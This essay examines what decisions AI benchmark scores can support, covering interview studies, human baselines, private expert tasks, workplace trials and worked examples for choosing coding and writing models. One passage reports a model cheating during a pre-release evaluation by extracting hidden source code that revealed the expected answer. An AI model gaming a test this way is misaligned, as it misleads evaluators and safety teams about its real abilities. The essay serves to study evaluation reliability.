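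For writing, the equivalent check is to have a grader from another company, or a small group of suitable readers, judge the same texts. Small gaps in ratings may also be due to chance. On Hemingway-bench in November 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash, and their ratings had margins of error of about 20 and 21 points. If those errors are independent, the margin for the difference is about 29 points, so the professional writers' votes don't show which model they would prefer in new comparisons.

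## Which decisions can a benchmark score support?

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who worked with AI models in research, product development or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about whether a better score was enough to act on.

For researchers, a benchmark score was often enough evidence. One team leader said that a paper won't get published if it doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product and policy usually wanted more evidence. A software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark score. A scientist who built safety tests got nervous when colleagues took a score as proof that a model was ready to launch.

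Bad scores influenced decisions more than good ones. A bad score could lead a team to look for a mistake, and a research engineer called a very low score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. This makes sense, because a model that can't fix a clearly described bug is unlikely to fix a vaguely described one, while a model that can may still write code that nobody wants to maintain. But faulty tests or a poor harness can lower every model's score, so a low score is a good reason to reject a model only if other models did much better under the same conditions.

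Hardy and colleagues interviewed only 19 people, 16 of them men, all in the United States in September 2024. They found participants partly through their own contacts and social media. People may also give benchmarks more weight than they admit to an interviewer. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

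### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford and a co-author of the interview study, explains the disagreement by separating two uses of a score. A developer can use it as a compass, to see whether the latest change improved a model, which requires only that the score move in the right direction. Someone outside the team may want it as a certificate that the model is ready to use, and for that purpose the level of the score has to be meaningful.

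Mistakes in the two uses also harm different people. When a benchmark misleads developers during training, they waste time and computing power on a change that didn't help. Wrongly certifying a finished system usually harms users who had no part in the measurement.

Koyejo thinks regulators have the hardest case. A company that distrusts a benchmark can try the model on a small scale before committing to it. A regulator often has to either act after the harm has happened or demand public evidence in advance from companies that will optimise for whatever test the rule specifies.

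A score that is useful for comparing models can mislead someone deciding whether a model is ready for a particular job. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team so that the model can sort incoming bug reports. The score may have been good evidence that the model was better than its predecessor, but not that it was ready to sort bug reports.

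Koyejo's distinction also applies to buyers. A company that has already decided to use a coding model mostly needs to know how the models rank, while a company deciding whether to use one at all needs to know how well they perform. METR's merge study was not an argument against comparing models, but METR wants people who forecast the effects of AI to treat benchmark scores as one piece of evidence among several.

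### Decisions that need a level

Knowing that one model beats another does little to help with some of the most important decisions. A forecaster may want to know when AI will replace a kind of work, and a regulator may have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

AI companies already make decisions of this kind. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to add stronger safeguards, regardless of how capable its rivals' models were.

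When OpenAI withdrew its support for the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, it said that evaluation results inform its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

Tests that reject correct code understate a model's ability. A buyer might then miss out on a useful tool, but a safety team might conclude that a dangerous model falls below a capability threshold. Contamination overstates ability, so a safety team can't assume that its errors are all on the cautious side.

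Cheating makes the level even harder to establish. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting this as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may miss a task that the model could have solved honestly. For a cybersecurity assessment, how the model extracted the code may be the most informative part of the attempt.

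### Comparing models with people

One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees described a benchmark of legal work on which all the models scored between 70% and 80%. Without a point of comparison, nobody could tell whether a law firm should rely on these models or wait for models that score 95%. If lawyers scored 60% on the same tasks, 70% would look very good.

A human baseline provides that comparison, but its meaning depends on who the people are. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors whose completion times it uses are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the models and have no special knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has maintained the same code for years might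 finish much sooner.

A time horizon also doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who reruns a failed task will therefore often see it fail again.

Many jobs need far better than a 50% success rate, but METR doesn't report a time horizon for 99% success. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR acknowledging that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because having few such tasks makes human baselines cheaper. If one mistake meant failing the task, more of the paid attempts would end without a usable completion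 time.

A model can also look better than people if the people gave up early. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR puts little weight on its human testers' success rate, because the testers had too little incentive to finish the long tasks.

Beating the human score means even less when people disagree about the right answer. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which convert texts into numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. The people came fourth overall. Models often did better than people on data that human annotators had labelled inconsistently, but a model may score well on such data only because it has learned the quirks of the labels. Fiction benchmarks would have the same problem, since readers often disagree about which story is better.

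Reporting rules can at least help readers spot a weak human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part and under what conditions, or to justify having no human baseline. Coding and writing benchmarks could adopt the same rule with little extra work.

A benchmark can also compare costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. METR compares this with what an AI agent achieves for the same money to find the budget above which human work is better value. A manager can use that threshold more easily than a pass rate, though it comes from only one project.

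### Private tasks written by experts

Experts can also write tasks that resemble their own work and keep them private. OpenAI had specialists do this for GDPval, a test of professional work, and had trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. A score then gives some evidence of how well a model does recognisable work, and the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. OpenAI calls the method "resource-intensive".

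*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of the cost. About five people reviewed each GDPval task while it was in preparation, and reviewing one model's output took 109 minutes on average. If checking a task takes as long as reviewing an output, 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations would need

44 × 30 × 5 × 109/60 ≈ 12,000 hours

of expert time. At $40 an hour, that is about $480,000, without counting the time to write the tasks. The paper has only low to medium confidence in this method of estimating the cost, but thinks it probably gives too low a figure.

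The same paper used models to generate at least 50 tasks for each of 43 occupations, for less than $1,000. It concedes that GDPval may still be the better test because of its data quality. A model that generates an accountant's tasks may leave out the awkward cases an accountant would remember.

Keeping tasks private also makes a score hard to interpret. Ganhotra cites the launch of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement gave no results for other companies' models and no details of how OpenAI chose or checked the tasks. Readers can't judge whether 73.1% is good, or whether the 4.6-point gain is larger than chance would produce.

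### Trials in the place of use

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do a job is to test it on that job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed assignments from OpenAI researchers without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
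| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered even more. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but on 25% of assignments to write the code that runs finished models. A manager who knew only the average could make a bad decision about whether to give agents either kind of work.

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents. If they learned which jobs agents do well and handed over more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. If they came to trust agents with harder jobs, the figures would understate the improvement. Assigning jobs to agents at random would avoid this, but agents would then get some jobs that nobody expects them to finish.

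Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and outsiders often can't check them. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, the assessment found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Although METR could publish its main conclusions, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

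### What benchmarks disclose

Most published benchmarks offer little help with these decisions. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, including NeurIPS.

| What the benchmark's paper did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it tested | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
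| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so two benchmarks for "reasoning" might test different things. Convenient tasks can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

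The percentages are approximate. Most papers were read in full by only one expert, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two experts reviewed separately (0.52 on a measure similar to kappa). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and only 5.7% of the benchmarks it covers test code generation. SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports, is more realistic than most of the benchmarks in the review.

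A benchmark's name can mislead readers about what its ranking of models shows. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same ability did. Safety benchmarks for the same concept, however, often ranked models quite differently. One measure of social bias agreed better with reasoning benchmarks than with other measures of bias. A customer who wants the safest model could therefore get a different answer from each benchmark. The study excluded long agent tasks and anything that needs human graders, so it doesn't show whether coding and fiction rankings have either problem.

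Ganhotra proposes a rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", that would make many faults easier to spot. Leaderboard owners would publish how people checked the tasks and which ones they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what was done to prevent leaks, and how uncertain the scores are. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, each model would get a second score on those alone. Companies would have to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks.

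The rule would have been useful for both versions of SWE-bench that OpenAI audited. OpenAI published its overall findings but, as Ganhotra points out, not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can exclude the tasks it judged broken and recalculate the scores. But publishing the unstated function names would give future models the missing answers. A benchmark's owner could publish the number of affected tasks and show the details only to an outside auditor. Even with a complete audit trail, Ganhotra's engineering director wouldn't know whether 70% is enough for sorting bug reports, because that depends on the team's own work.

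### A team choosing a coding model

A software developer in Hardy and colleagues' study said that to find the best model for a task, "you basically just need to test it for that task". Public rankings can still save a team much of that work. For example, a company that wants a model to fix bugs in its booking system can drop any model that is far behind on several recent benchmarks, provided the harnesses and time limits were similar. That might leave three models whose scores are too close to separate.

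The team then needs its own test. It could take 40 bugs that its programmers recently fixed, remove the fixes from the models' copy of the project, and run all three models in the harness it plans to use. The code is private, so the fixes aren't on the web. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees made sure that model providers would not keep or train on the company's test data, a precaution that lets a team reuse the same bugs.

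The team's programmers should review the patches without knowing which model wrote them. The patches should include some of the original human fixes, so the team can learn how strict the reviewers are. In METR's merge study, the maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would need to write the fix themselves. If the team records the same two times, it can work out what merge rate it needs.

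If a review takes r minutes, writing a fix takes t minutes, and the team can merge a share m of the model's patches, the average time per bug with the model is

r + (1 − m) × t

because a programmer reviews every patch and then writes a new fix for each one that fails. This is less than t only if m is greater than r/t.

| | Team new to the code | Team that knows the code well |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write a fix | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
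| Time to review a patch | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Merge rate needed to save time | 25% | 75% |
| Average time per bug if 60% of patches are good enough | 39 minutes | 23 minutes |

With the same model and merge rate, the first team saves 21 minutes per bug and the second loses three. Reviews would probably take longer in unfamiliar code, which would narrow the difference. The formula also leaves out the damage from bad patches that pass review and the help programmers may get from patches they can't merge. Still, the comparison shows why no single score on a public benchmark can be "good enough" for everyone.

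Forty bugs are enough for this decision. If the team could merge 24 of a model's 40 patches, the merge rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Anywhere in that range, from 45% to 75%, the model would save time for the team that is new to the code and at best break even for the team that knows it well.

Forty bugs are too few to rank the three finalists unless one is much better. If two models get different results on 10 of the bugs, one has to succeed on at least 9 of them before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If all three pass the required merge rate and none is clearly ahead, the team can reasonably pick the cheapest. It should first read the rejected patches, because the merge rate counts a patch rejected for a clumsy variable name the same as one that deletes customers' bookings.

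### An editor choosing a writing model

Now suppose a magazine editor wants first drafts of short comic pieces, such as our scene narrated by a parked car. A public ranking is less useful here, because Arena's voters and Surge AI's professional writers rank many of the same models differently. The editor can rule out models that do badly with both groups, then choose four from near the top of the ranking whose judges are more like the magazine's readers.

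For the test, the editor could give each model 20 real briefs from past issues, with the examples and instructions the magazine would normally supply. Generating the drafts costs very little. Collecting conversations, code and essays from nine leading models for *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) cost about $212, and the essays from one cheap model cost four cents.

Reading the drafts takes the most time. Four models and one human writer would produce 100 pieces for the 20 briefs. If each is 600 words long, a person who reads 240 words a minute would need a little over four hours to read them all. Three readers from the magazine's audience could rank the five pieces for each brief, shown without names and in random order. The human pieces should be unpublished, or a regular reader might recognise them.

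The editor should count the briefs each model wins, where a win means that most of the three readers preferred it. Counting all 60 votes separately would exaggerate the evidence, because a brief that happens to suit one model will sway all three readers. A model would have to win at least 15 of the 20 briefs against another before the editor could fairly call it better. Two equally good models would split the briefs 14 to 6 or wider about 12% of the time.

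Rankings alone won't show whether any of the drafts are usable. The editor could mark, without knowing who wrote each piece, whether it could be published with half an hour's editing. If 12 of the 20 human pieces qualify and only 3 of the best model's, the magazine has little use for that model's first drafts, whatever its place on a leaderboard. The editor should also read each model's 20 drafts in a row, because readers who see one draft per brief may not notice that a model has used the same joke six times.

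The editor should record who the readers were, what they saw and exactly what question they answered, so that when a new model comes out, new readers can judge it under the same conditions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how research papers from 2023 to 2025 reported human judgements of longer texts, and found that many left out important details. The editor can also use the old verdicts to check whether a model grader agrees with the readers well enough to sort the next batch of drafts.
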